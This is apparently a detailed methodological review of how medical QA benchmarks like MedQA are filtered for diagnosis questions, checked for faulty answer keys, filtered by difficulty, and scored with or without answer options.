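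A language model can judge what a question asks for even when the wording is unusual. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt that tells the model to answer YES if the question presents a clinical scenario and its main goal is to identify the most likely diagnosis, and NO otherwise. Two general practitioners then reviewed the results independently, and the team removed any case whose inclusion was disputed. The finished benchmark has 1,387 cases, with 292 from MedQA, 449 from MedMCQA and 646 from a set of NEJM cases. The 292 MedQA cases are only those that remained after every step, so their number can't be used to estimate how common diagnosis questions are in MedQA.

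The prompt combines two criteria, a flaw that is easy to copy. It checks both whether the question asks for a diagnosis and whether it gives enough information to make one. A NO could therefore mean that the item was about treatment or that it was a diagnosis question with too few findings. Using two prompts would separate these reasons. The doctors can remove treatment questions that the model wrongly accepted, but they never see the diagnosis questions it wrongly rejected.

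In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) required each item to pass two checks. The question had to require the test-taker to infer a disease from a patient's signs and symptoms, which excluded questions about the next step in management or the mechanism of a disease. The answer options had to be diseases rather than symptoms or names of tests.

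Checking the answer options settles how to classify most questions that ask for a "cause". If the options are heart failure, asthma, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, the item is a diagnosis question however it is worded, but if they are four enzymes, it isn't. Options that name organisms are still a problem, since a strict reading of the second check would reject the chlamydia item, where three of the four options are bacteria. The 108 MedQA cases in this benchmark don't give a yield either, because Zhan and colleagues balanced the final set at 78 cases for each of six disease groups.

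Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort MedQA questions into three groups. They wanted to train a system that searches medical texts and ends with the name of a disease, so they had no use for questions with any other kind of answer:

| Group | What the answer is | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A disease or condition | 787 |
| Suitable for text search, but not diagnosis | An anatomical structure or physical sign | 1,743 |
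| Unsuitable | Pharmacology, biochemistry or a dose | 1,131 |

The groups add up to 3,661 questions, so the 787 diagnosis questions make up 21.5% of those sorted. But 3,661 doesn't match the size of the full English part of MedQA (12,723 questions) or any of its three splits. The team may have removed some questions first or sorted only a selection. If the 787 were all the diagnosis questions in the full English part, their share would be 6.2%. The 21.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about MedQA as a whole.

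Some questions also fit none of the three categories well, such as which scan to order or how likely a patient is to recover. This matters little if the only aim is to collect diagnosis questions, but it makes the sizes of the other two groups hard to interpret.

Benchmark builders can avoid these difficulties by recording each question's type when they collect it. MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, includes such labels, so researchers can select only the diagnosis questions. Miao and colleagues count 1,050 of these among its 2,450 items (43%), along with 746 about treatment and 654 about basic science.

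### Why one dataset yields such different shares

The table adds MeDxBench, whose builders, Sanghvi and colleagues, also drew on MedQA:

| Filter | Questions screened | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed phrases (Jia and colleagues) | 10,178 | 719 | 7.1% |
| Fixed filter on the query (Kriz and colleagues) | 1,272 | 129 | 10.1% |
| Rules for MeDxBench (Sanghvi and colleagues) | About 12,000 | 1,489 | About 12% |
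| Three groups (Miao and colleagues) | 3,661 | 787 | 21.5% |

Part of the spread comes from how the teams identified diagnosis questions. A filter that searches for a phrase finds only questions containing it, while a model can also find questions that ask for a cause or a disorder in other words. The teams may also have differed on whether to count organisms and other borderline answers as diagnoses.

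Some filters also remove questions for reasons unrelated to question type, which lowers the yield. The MeDxBench rules, for instance, screened out duplicates and very short cases. The shares also have different denominators. If a team discards unsuitable questions before counting, diagnosis questions will make up a larger share of what is left.

So none of the four percentages measures the share of MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis. Estimating that share from a yield requires knowing how often the filter keeps questions that don't ask for a diagnosis and how often it drops questions that do.

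### Measuring a filter's errors

Precision is the share of the kept questions that really are diagnosis questions. Recall is the share of all diagnosis questions that the filter kept. They are linked to the yield by a simple formula:

true share = yield × precision / recall.

Suppose a phrase filter keeps 7.1% of the questions in a dataset with perfect precision. If 20% of the dataset consists of diagnosis questions, the filter's recall is only about 35%. Reviewing only the questions it kept would reveal no errors, because the errors are all diagnosis questions it rejected.

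To estimate both numbers, a builder needs a sample that doctors have labelled by hand. The builder first writes down the rule for organisms, genes and causes, so that two people reading the same item will agree. Two doctors then label the sample independently, without seeing the filter's decisions, and settle their disagreements. The sample should include a fixed number of questions the filter kept and a fixed number it rejected. With a filter that keeps 7% of questions, a plain random sample of 200 MedQA questions would include only about 14 kept ones, far too few to measure the filter's precision.

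The filter used by Jia and colleagues kept 719 questions and rejected 9,459. Suppose doctors label 100 of the kept questions and find that 97 ask for a diagnosis. Precision is then 97%, so the filter found about 697 true diagnosis questions. Suppose they also label 200 of the rejected questions and find that 20 (10%) ask for a diagnosis in different wording. The filter therefore missed about 946 diagnosis questions. Recall is 697 / (697 + 946), or 42%, and about 16% of all the questions ask for a diagnosis.

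Recall could plausibly be as low as 33% or as high as 53%, because finding 20 diagnosis questions in a sample of 200 rejected ones is consistent with a true rate of 6.6% to 14.9%. The rejected set is large, so even a small error rate means many missed questions, and most of the labelling effort should go into that set.

For a benchmark, low precision is usually worse than low recall, because with treatment questions in the final set, the score no longer measures only diagnosis. Low recall makes the benchmark smaller. It also skews the benchmark if the missed questions differ from the kept ones, for example if the filter removed most of the questions about infections. Doctors can check for this with the same sample by comparing the diseases in the diagnosis questions they found among the kept and the rejected questions.

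### Reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy questions

Thapa and colleagues divided medical questions into those that require several steps of inference and those that only require recalling a fact. This distinction is separate from question type. Their examples of reasoning-heavy questions include both the mechanic who needs treatment and a newborn whose condition the test-taker has to diagnose.

Experts labelled 1,861 MedXpertQA questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge, but only 1,050 of the questions ask for a diagnosis. Even if all 1,050 are labelled as reasoning, at least 811 other questions are too. Selecting questions by the reasoning label would therefore include many about treatment and basic science.

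Thapa and colleagues used the labels to train PubMedBERT, a small language model first trained on medical research abstracts, to sort questions automatically. On 100 held-out test questions, half from each group, the classifier agreed with the labels on 81. A medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed on 79. The classifier is about as good as a person at this task, mainly because people don't agree very well on what counts as reasoning.

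Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be longer, and a formula that used only word count reached 72%, nine points below the classifier. On a test of 100 questions, that difference is too small to be sure how much the classifier has learned beyond length. This is a concern for exam vignettes, which are long whether or not the question at the end is difficult.

The team then ran the classifier on 11 medical benchmarks, including MedQA, and it marked 32.8% of all questions as reasoning-heavy. To check this, an expert labelled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 from each of the classifier's two groups, and agreed with it on 85. If the errors were spread evenly, 85% of the questions marked as reasoning and 15% of those marked as knowledge would need reasoning, which would put the corrected share at about 38%. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of about a third.

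The pooled share is also a poor guide to any single benchmark. The 11 benchmarks include MedMCQA and others with many short factual questions. MedQA's share is probably well above a third, since almost all of its American questions have a full vignette and the classifier tends to label longer questions as reasoning.

Models did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. The team's version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, answered 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions correctly and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. Thapa and colleagues also tested what happened when they started each model's reply with a hesitant wrong answer and let the model continue from there. The accuracy of MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and across models accuracy fell more on reasoning-heavy questions.

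The 12-point gap may not be entirely due to reasoning, however. MedXpertQA labels about three-quarters of its questions as reasoning, so the reasoning-heavy group contains many questions from that benchmark. They were designed to be hard, and each has ten options, so a blind guess succeeds only 10% of the time, compared with 20% or 25% on most of the other tests. A comparison within one benchmark, with the same number of options for every question, would be more convincing.

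### Diagnosis by counting words

Jia and colleagues collected their 719 questions for an experiment that is relevant to whether a diagnosis benchmark should keep only the questions that need reasoning. They built a program that picks a diagnosis by counting how often words appear together, and compared it with language models trained on the same text.

The program first has GPT-4o read the vignette without the query and list five clinical findings. For the woman with the drooping eyelid, these were double vision, difficulty climbing stairs, muscle weakness, drooping eyelid and diminished motor strength. The program then searches a very large body of text and counts how often each of the five candidate diagnoses appears, both overall and within 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each finding. Finally, it turns these counts into a score for each diagnosis and picks the diagnosis with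 the highest score.

The score comes from Bayes' rule, with the simplifying assumption that the findings are independent of each other once the disease is known. The probability of a disease *d* is then proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the probability of each finding in people who have it. Counts in the text stand in for both. If *C*(*d*) is the number of times the disease appears and *C*(*d*, *x*) the number of times it appears near finding *x*, then *C*(*d*, *x*)/*C*(*d*) stands in for the probability of the finding. Multiplying these terms for *k* findings and taking logarithms gives

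*S*(*d*) = sum of log *C*(*d*, *x*) over the *k* findings − (*k* − 1) log *C*(*d*).

The program adds 0.001 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The last term keeps a disease from ranking first just because people write about it a lot. In the example, myasthenia gravis scored −25.7 and the runner-up, polymyositis, scored −30.2, which makes myasthenia gravis nearly 90 times as probable by this method. Multiple sclerosis, a far more familiar disease, came last.

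Jia and colleagues used two bodies of text. One was Dolma, the pretraining text of a small open model called OLMo. The other was RedPajama, an open imitation of the text behind Meta's LLaMA:

| Text | Counting program | Language model trained on that text or its like |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo Instruct 7B) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

Each question has five options, so after the usual correction for guessing, the program's score of 46.7% means that it could work out about a third of the questions. It did somewhat better on questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam (51.2%) than on those from the later steps (44.3%), which require more clinical judgement. On MedMCQA the program and OLMo were again close, at 52.7% and 54.9%.

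A more sophisticated program of the same kind would probably do better, because this one treats "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated. In one question, the correct answer was hypertensive emergency, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but that phrase never appeared near "throbbing headache" in the text. When Jia and colleagues added three synonyms for the headache, the correct answer moved from fourth place to first.

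The language models could have reached similar scores without counting as the program did. The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected if their correct answers were unrelated. The program alone was right on 21.9%, and OLMo alone on 19.3%. If OLMo had worked in much the same way as the program, both would have been right on many more of the same questions.

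The program also relied on GPT-4o to choose which five findings to count, which a doctor would call part of the diagnostic work. Using GPT-4o made a modest difference, though, since accuracy on Dolma fell only to 44.0% when a weaker model chose the findings.

OLMo 7B and LLaMA 65B are also old and weak by current standards. The best models of 2026 answer about 97% of MedQA questions correctly, far more than this kind of counting does. Still, the experiment shows that a fair number of diagnosis questions contain findings so closely tied to one disease that simple association is enough to answer them.

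A question can test diagnosis even if it takes little reasoning. A doctor who has seen shingles many times recognises the rash at once, and much of ordinary practice is like this. Keeping only reasoning-heavy questions would remove the textbook cases and shift the benchmark towards puzzles, which would affect scores. It seems better to label question type and need for reasoning separately, and to report a score for each combination. The counting program, which only associates symptoms with disease names, could then serve as a second baseline, above blind guessing. A model that barely beats it hasn't shown that it can do more than make those associations.

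### What filtering costs

Filtering makes a test smaller and its score less precise. For an accuracy *A* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*).

At an accuracy of 90%, the published sets give these margins:

| Set of questions | Number | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA test set, unfiltered | 1,273 | ±1.6 |
| Phrase filter on the training set (Jia and colleagues) | 719 | ±2.2 |
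| MedQA questions used in the evaluation by Miao and colleagues | 200 | ±4.2 |
| Query filter on MediQ (Kriz and colleagues) | 129 | ±5.2 |

Keeping a tenth of the questions about triples the margin of error. With 129 questions, a model that scores 90% could have a true accuracy from about 85% to 95%, so most of the strong models would be indistinguishable.

Kriz and colleagues added 140 dermatology cases to their 129, then removed cases that overlapped with the diseases or specialties used in training. That left 95 dermatology cases and 92 from other specialties. After training, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on the dermatology cases (four more correct answers) and from 84.8% to 90.2% on the others (five more). Both versions of the model were tested on the same cases, which makes the comparison more sensitive than the margins in the table suggest, but a gain of four cases is still very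 small.

A builder can regain some precision by filtering all 12,723 English questions in MedQA instead of only the test set. If 10.1% passed the filter, as in Kriz and colleagues' work, that would give about 1,290 diagnosis questions, roughly as many as the whole unfiltered test set. But developers of medical models often train on MedQA's training questions. Thapa and colleagues, for example, trained a model on 7,627 reasoning-heavy questions from MedQA and two other collections. Such a model's score on the extra questions would partly reflect that training.

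However, a precise score is of little use if it covers the wrong questions. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a 1,273-question test ask for a diagnosis, and a model gets 80% of those right and 91% of the others. Its overall score is 90%, with a narrow margin of error, but readers can't tell from it that the model gets one diagnosis in five wrong. It is best to keep every question, publish a label for each one's type, and report the diagnosis score next to the overall one with its own, wider margin.

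## Removing wrong, unanswerable and overly easy questions

A question that asks for a diagnosis can still be a poor test of diagnostic ability. Its answer key may be wrong, its vignette may leave out something the test-taker needs, or two of its options may be equally good. Benchmark builders have doctors check the questions for these faults. Many builders also delete questions that models usually answer correctly, which tends to raise the share of faulty questions among those that remain.

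### How an item can be faulty

An answer key can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. For example, an item with "Asperger's syndrome" as its key went out of date in 2013, when the DSM-5 merged that condition into autism spectrum disorder. Keys about treatment probably go out of date faster, because treatment guidelines change more often than disease definitions.

When a question is missing information, it was usually lost in scraping. Exam websites show pictures with some questions, and a program that copies only the text omits them. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a practising physician review samples from four question sets. In one MedQA question that the physician judged unanswerable, a 23-year-old woman sees a doctor because she is embarrassed about her nails. She has no history of serious illness, takes no medicines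 and looks well. The question refers to a photograph of her nails, which MedQA doesn't include, and asks which other finding she is most likely to have. Pitted nails would suggest psoriasis and thick yellow ones a fungal infection, but the text doesn't describe the nails.

A question can sometimes be answered even when its figure is missing. Another item on the physician's list is about the next step in care for a 63-year-old man with chest pain, but his electrocardiogram is missing. From the irregular pulse of 136 and blood pressure of 85/55 given in the text, a doctor could guess that he has atrial fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm, and needs an electric shock to correct it.

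Scraping can also lose single characters. The physician found a question in MedMCQA, the Indian exam collection, that begins "Blockers are indicated in", and presumed it was about beta-blockers. The Greek letter β may have been lost in conversion. A builder can find many damaged items by searching for phrases such as "is shown" or "refer to the summary above", but someone has to read the results, because "shown" may also introduce a table of blood tests that is still in the question.

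The third fault, having more than one defensible answer, is the hardest to establish. Most MedQA questions ask for the "most likely" or "best" option, so a question is faulty only if competent doctors can't say which of two plausible options is better.

### The relabelling of MedQA for Med-Gemini

The most thorough published check of MedQA is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which presented Med-Gemini, a group of medical models from Google. The best of these models, which could search the web, scored 91.1% on the MedQA test set. To find out how much the questions themselves limited the score, the team had doctors relabel all 1,273 test questions.

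They recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States and collected at least three independent ratings for each question. A rating took 255 seconds on average, so three for every question would come to about 270 hours of work. The doctors worked in two steps:

1. The doctor saw the question and its four options, but not the answer key. The doctor chose every option that seemed appropriate, or none, and said whether the question referred to anything that was missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result. If so, the doctor also said whether having it would change the answer.
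2. The doctor then saw the key and could either keep the first answer or change it.

Hiding the key at first matters because a doctor who already knows the answer may not notice that the vignette lacks the evidence for it. Showing the key afterwards also matters, because it may remind the doctor of something they overlooked. Saab and colleagues counted a key as wrong only if the doctor's final answer still left it out, and a question as ambiguous if the final answer included more than one option.

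They then combined the ratings by vote. For each question they drew a committee of three from its raters, allowing the same rater to be drawn more than once, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results depended on who was on the committee. With a unanimous vote required, the committees found these faults on average:

| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
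| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong answer key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one defensible answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. When the committees decided by majority vote, accuracy rose to 92.9%, but they discarded up to 20.9% of the test. Removing questions with wrong answer keys changed the score most, while removing those with missing information or several defensible answers hardly changed it.

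The gain is small because Med-Gemini had matched the answer key on most of the discarded questions, including roughly 80% of those removed by unanimous vote, as calculated from the published percentages. Faulty questions account for about 16 of its 113 errors, so in 2024 most of the errors still came from the model.

The percentages are less certain than they look. On average, raters marked no more than half of the same answers as correct before they saw the key, and about three-quarters afterwards. The key presumably reminded some raters of a fact, but others may have deferred to it, which would hide real errors. On the other hand, these were primary care doctors answering questions from every specialty, and nobody had told them to look anything up, so they may have been wrong when they disagreed with the key.

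The team drew committees with repeats, so the same rater could fill more than one place, which also blurs the difference between the majority and unanimous votes. If one of three raters thinks an answer key is wrong, that rater will fill at least two of the three places in 7 of 27 draws, producing a "majority" against the key about 26% of the time. The same rater will fill all three places, producing a "unanimous" vote, in 1 of 27 draws. The 20.9% therefore includes many questions that only one doctor doubted. A unanimous vote seems the better rule for deleting questions, while a majority vote is more useful for choosing which ones to review again.

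### Later checks

In their review, Warner and colleagues use examples of faulty items to confirm that MedQA still contained unanswerable questions in 2026, but they give no error rate.

In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined questions from eight existing collections, including MedQA, into a benchmark called MedicalAgentsBench. Four medical students in their clinical years checked the questions after a practice session on ten examples. When a student flagged a question, the group discussed it and removed it if at least two students agreed that the concern was valid. They removed 21 questions: 5 for wrong answers, 5 for too little clinical context and 11 for testing something clinically irrelevant. 862 questions remained.

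The check on MedXpertQA, the set of difficult questions mentioned earlier, dealt partly with a different problem. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword the questions, so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and write extra distractors. Licensed doctors then reviewed all 4,683 questions and recorded these errors:

| Type of error | Text questions | Questions with images |
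|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable options | 399 | – |
| Information inconsistency | 73 | 217 |
| Narrative inconsistency | 5 | 70 |
| Question formatting | 15 | 100 |
| Option formatting | 21 | – |
| Unreasonable options | 15 | – |
| Text revealing the question's source | – | 53 |
| Total | 528 | 440 |

If no question had two errors, the doctors flagged about a fifth of the questions in each part. They deleted 223 of these and corrected most of the others.

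Inapplicable options make up three-quarters of the errors in the text part, where the models had expanded each question to ten options. These counts therefore reflect the quality of machine-written distractors more than that of the original exams. Each added distractor could also be a second right answer. If each has a 1% chance of being defensible, a question with six new distractors has about a 6% chance of containing at least one defensible one.

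A builder who knows that a question is unanswerable or otherwise faulty can use it to test whether a model expresses uncertainty, instead of deleting it. MetaMedQA, one of the sets in the Medmarks suite, extends MedQA with unanswerable, ambiguous and fictional questions, and gives the model options for expressing uncertainty.

### The score ceiling

Suppose 5% of the keys in a test are wrong. A model that always gives the medically right answer will lose the mark on every one of those questions, and will score 95%. More generally, if a share *e* of the keys are wrong and a model is medically right on a share *a* of four-option questions, its expected score is

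*A* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)/3.

The second term covers cases in which the model's mistake happens to match the wrong key, assuming that its mistakes are spread evenly across the other three options. For a perfect model, the second term is zero and the score is 1 − *e*. To score higher, a model has to choose answers that are medically wrong. It might do so because it saw the questions and keys in training, or because it learned an outdated fact from the same sources as the question writer.

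MedQA scores are now close to this limit, which is 97.1% if 2.9% of the answer keys are wrong, as the unanimous vote suggested. The top scorer, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 96.86%. It missed 40 questions, and an estimated 37 questions have wrong keys. We can't tell from the score whether these are mostly the same questions, in which case the model has almost nothing left to get right, or mostly different ones, in which case it agreed with many wrong keys and also made real mistakes.

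The other two faults should lower the highest achievable score further. A perfect doctor who guessed blindly when information was missing, and picked at random between two defensible answers, would score about 94%. Several models have scored higher. Many of the questions with lost figures, like the one about the man with chest pain, can probably be answered from the remaining text, but some models may also have seen the answers.

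Wrong answer keys can also put the worse of two models first. On a 1,273-question test with 64 wrong keys, about 5%, two models could both answer every correctly keyed question right. If the first also gives the medically right answer to the other 64, it scores 95%. If the second chooses the wrong key on 13 of them, it scores 96%, even though its answers are less medically accurate. A one-point difference between leading models may therefore be no evidence of which one diagnoses better.

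Saab and colleagues report faults for the whole test set, so the highest achievable score on its diagnosis questions alone is unknown. Checking only those questions would take fairly little work. At the same pace, three ratings for each of the 129 diagnosis questions that Kriz and colleagues selected would take about 27 hours.

Checking only the questions that a strong model got wrong saves more time, but corrections can then only raise that model's score or leave it unchanged, because nobody looks for questions where the model's answer matches a wrong answer key. A builder who does this should also check a random sample of the questions the model got right, and publish the list of deleted questions so that others can score models with and without them.

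### Filtering by difficulty

When most models answer most questions correctly, the easy questions make a benchmark more expensive to run but hardly help distinguish the models. Benchmark builders therefore remove them, usually by running several models and checking which questions they get wrong.

For MedicalAgentsBench, Shao and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. GPT-4o scores 88.2% on the full MedQA test set and 32.2% on the 100 MedQA questions they selected.

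To filter questions, Zuo and colleagues first used the recorded answers of human test-takers and then ran small models four times each on every question. They dropped any question that a small model answered correctly all four times. They kept questions that every model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got wrong. The two stages reduced 37,543 questions to 4,737, about one in eight.

Shao and colleagues say GPT-4o's fall to 32.2% confirms that the selected questions need deeper reasoning. But if fewer than half of the models answer each question correctly, their average score must be below 50%, whatever the questions are about.

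Luck alone could produce such a drop. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of getting any question right, and every question is equally hard. On about 5% of the questions, fewer than five models will answer correctly. The models average 37% on this "hard" set, but they would average about 70% if they took it again. Rerunning the models on the selected questions and using only the new scores would remove this effect.

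The students provided better evidence by rating how many steps of inference each of 180 questions needs. Half the questions came from the hard sets, and the students rated these as needing more steps. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the filter found questions that need more reasoning, although the size of the drop in scores doesn't measure how much more.

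Removing the questions a model solves also biases later comparisons against that model. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and a builder deletes every question the first one solves, the first scores zero on the remaining questions and the second still scores 80%. Real filters have a milder effect because they combine several models, and models tend to fail on the same questions, but they still disadvantage the models used for filtering. This may have happened in MedXpertQA, where the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in filtering scored 21.3% on the text questions, below the 24.5% of Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in filtering. A fair comparison should leave out the filtering models or at least mark them.

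### Why difficulty filters collect faulty questions

A question with a wrong key looks very hard, because good models and good doctors all get it "wrong". Let *f* be the share of wrong keys before filtering, *s* the share of those questions that pass the filter, and *t* the share of sound questions that pass it. Afterwards, the share of wrong keys is

*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*t*).

Suppose 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and a filter for easy questions keeps 90% of the questions with wrong keys and 8% of the sound ones. Questions with wrong keys then make up 26% of the filtered test. With stronger filtering models, which leave only 2% of the sound questions, the figure rises to 58%, because a larger share of better models' apparent failures are due to faults in the test.

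Using human answers instead of models avoids the dependence on particular models, but not this problem. Zuo and colleagues measured difficulty for people with the Brier score. For a question with *N* options it is

*B* = (1/*N*) × sum of (*y* − *q*)² over the options,

where *y* is 1 for the key and 0 for the others, and *q* is the share of people who chose that option. If everyone picks the key, *B* is 0. If the key is wrong and everyone picks the medically right answer, a four-option question scores 0.5, the highest value possible. The measure also rates a question as harder when the wrong answers all fall on one distractor. With 60% of people choosing the key, *B* is 0.08 if the other 40% agree on one option and 0.053 if they divide evenly among three. A single popular distractor may be a clever trap, but it may also be a second correct answer.

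One remedy is to delete both the questions that no model answers correctly and those that nearly all models do. This removes many questions with wrong answer keys, but it also removes the hardest sound questions, where a better model could show its advantage. The selection also still depends on which models were used to filter the questions.

Having doctors review the questions that survive is slower but keeps the hard, sound ones. It also uses their time efficiently, because a larger share of the questions left after filtering are faulty. If 3% of keys are wrong, a reviewer reads about 33 questions to find one, but only about four if the share is 26%. The models' answers can help reviewers decide where to start. When several strong models agree on an option that isn't the key, the key is suspect, whereas scattered answers suggest that the question is missing information or is just hard.

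However, reviewers have to be able to tell a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. The students who checked MedicalAgentsBench removed only five questions for wrong answers. If the true share were near 26%, the 100 MedQA questions alone would have contained about 26. That estimate may be too pessimistic, but the students may also have accepted some wrong answers as correct. For questions that most models fail, it would be more reliable to have specialists give their own answers before they see the key.

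## Choosing between answer options and free-text answers

A benchmark can list answer options or require the model to name the disease in its own words. Options make scoring easy, because a program only has to compare letters. With free text, a person or another model has to judge whether "heart attack" and "acute myocardial infarction" are the same answer. In two large comparisons from 2026, models scored on average 20 and 31 points lower without options, but part of that gap comes from the questions and the scoring.

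### What the options give away

Answer options limit the possible diseases to four or five. A doctor seeing the man with pain on urinating, without MedQA's list, would also have to consider gonorrhoea, which the options leave out. It is probably the hardest disease to tell from chlamydia here, because it spreads the same way, causes the same pain and doesn't grow in a routine urine culture either.

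Besides ruling options out, a model can recall the usual features of each disease listed and compare them with the vignette. This is easier than thinking of the disease unprompted.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found evidence of this while studying how models respond to advice. They asked for a free-text diagnosis and then showed the model a message with other people's opinions. With no message, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right in about 76% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 59.4% when the message named only a wrong disease, but rose to 82.9% when the message named a wrong disease and the right one, without saying how many doctors favoured each. Naming both diseases seems to have raised accuracy by about seven points, even though the message added no new findings about the patient.

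Finally, the wording of the options may hint at the right answer, which may be longer than the others, more carefully qualified, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. Such cues may be one reason models in the MediQ study did better than random guessing when given no information about the patient.

### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the effect of answer options by giving twelve models the same questions with and without them. They used 2,576 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. They left out a fourth benchmark, PubMedQA, because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the text of the correct option.

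Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points, and the two medical models, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most:

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
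| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

On MedQA alone, the mean fell from 88.0% to 59.3% without answer options. The ranking also changed. MedGemma 27B was slightly ahead of Mistral Large 3 with options but almost nine points behind without them. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus were practically tied with options and five points apart without them, so free text can separate models that multiple choice no longer separates.

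### How much of the fall is lost ability

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the choices. Guessing explains 12 of the 31 points, because a model that can name 50.9% of the answers unaided and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The other 19 could come from eliminating wrong options and recognizing the right one, or from the way the experiment worked.

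Some questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA item in the set asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, which has many correct answers if no options are given. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, whereas *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) filtered MedQA when converting it into free-text questions for training. It removed questions that ask for an exception or the least likely option, questions with missing images, and questions whose answer can't be determined from the text alone.

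Other questions have several good answers, only one of which was among the original options. For the 67-year-old smoker described earlier, the answer in the key is an abdominal ultrasound. Without the options, a doctor might well order a low-dose chest CT scan, which American guidelines recommend for heavy smokers of his age. A judge comparing that answer with the key would mark it wrong, even though it is good medicine.

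The checks on the judge don't cover this problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed that accepted answers were much closer to the key in wording than rejected ones. The judge also accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one, but these are the easy cases. In a harder test, a veterinarian reviewed 25 acceptances and 25 rejections and agreed with 49 of the 50. In the other, which the veterinarian rated borderline, the model had answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in both strands.

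The veterinarian found no errors in 25 rejections, but the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The judge rejected about half of all free-text answers, so correcting such errors would raise the mean by at most about seven points. Mistakes in matching answers to the key therefore can't explain most of the fall. But the veterinarian was checking verdicts against the key, so the review can't show how many answers differed from the key but were still medically sound.

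The models also seem to have reasoned less without options. The published token counts, which include the question, average about 1,600 per question for MedGemma 27B with options and 180 without, and about 5,700 and 530 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The three models with the largest drops in accuracy also had the largest proportional drops in tokens, so their extra losses may partly reflect shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.7 Plus used only about a quarter fewer tokens and its accuracy still fell by 28.9 points.

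The comparison by Fang and colleagues is more relevant to a diagnostic benchmark because all of their 1,035 cases ask for a diagnosis. Seven models received each case in pieces over several turns, and their mean accuracy fell from 76.9% with answer options to 57.0% without them. Accuracy fell by only 14 points on the MedMCQA cases, compared with 36 points on the unfiltered MedMCQA questions in the other study. The models and procedures differed, but the contrast suggests that much of the larger fall came from questions that depend on their options. Accuracy can also fall sharply on diagnosis questions, however, as it did by 35 points on a set of public dermatology cases.

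In the same study, MedGemma 27B lost 11 points on MedQA cases without answer options, while the three general-purpose models lost between 17 and 28. This casts doubt on the idea that medical models depend more on answer options than general-purpose models do.

The scoring may have understated these drops. When simpler rules couldn't settle an answer, a judge model saw the original options and picked the one that best described the answer. If a model answered "non-gonococcal urethritis" for the man with pain on urinating, such a judge could match it to chlamydia, the most common cause, even though the model never named the bacterium. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted.

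### Taking away the right answer

Another way to test whether models depend on a familiar answer is to remove the correct option and keep the others. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In the other 32, another option presumably became defensible once the best one was gone.

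Six models answered both versions with step-by-step reasoning. Among models built to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, a net loss of six questions, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.59% to 79.41%. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not built to reason this way, fell from 80.88% to 42.65%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the article's text and table disagree about which model lost how much.

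Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same, but the new option also changes the task. The original only requires the model to find the best of four answers, while the altered version requires it to decide that the best of the remaining three isn't good enough. If the question is which of the listed diseases is "most likely", one of them always is, even if it fits the case poorly.

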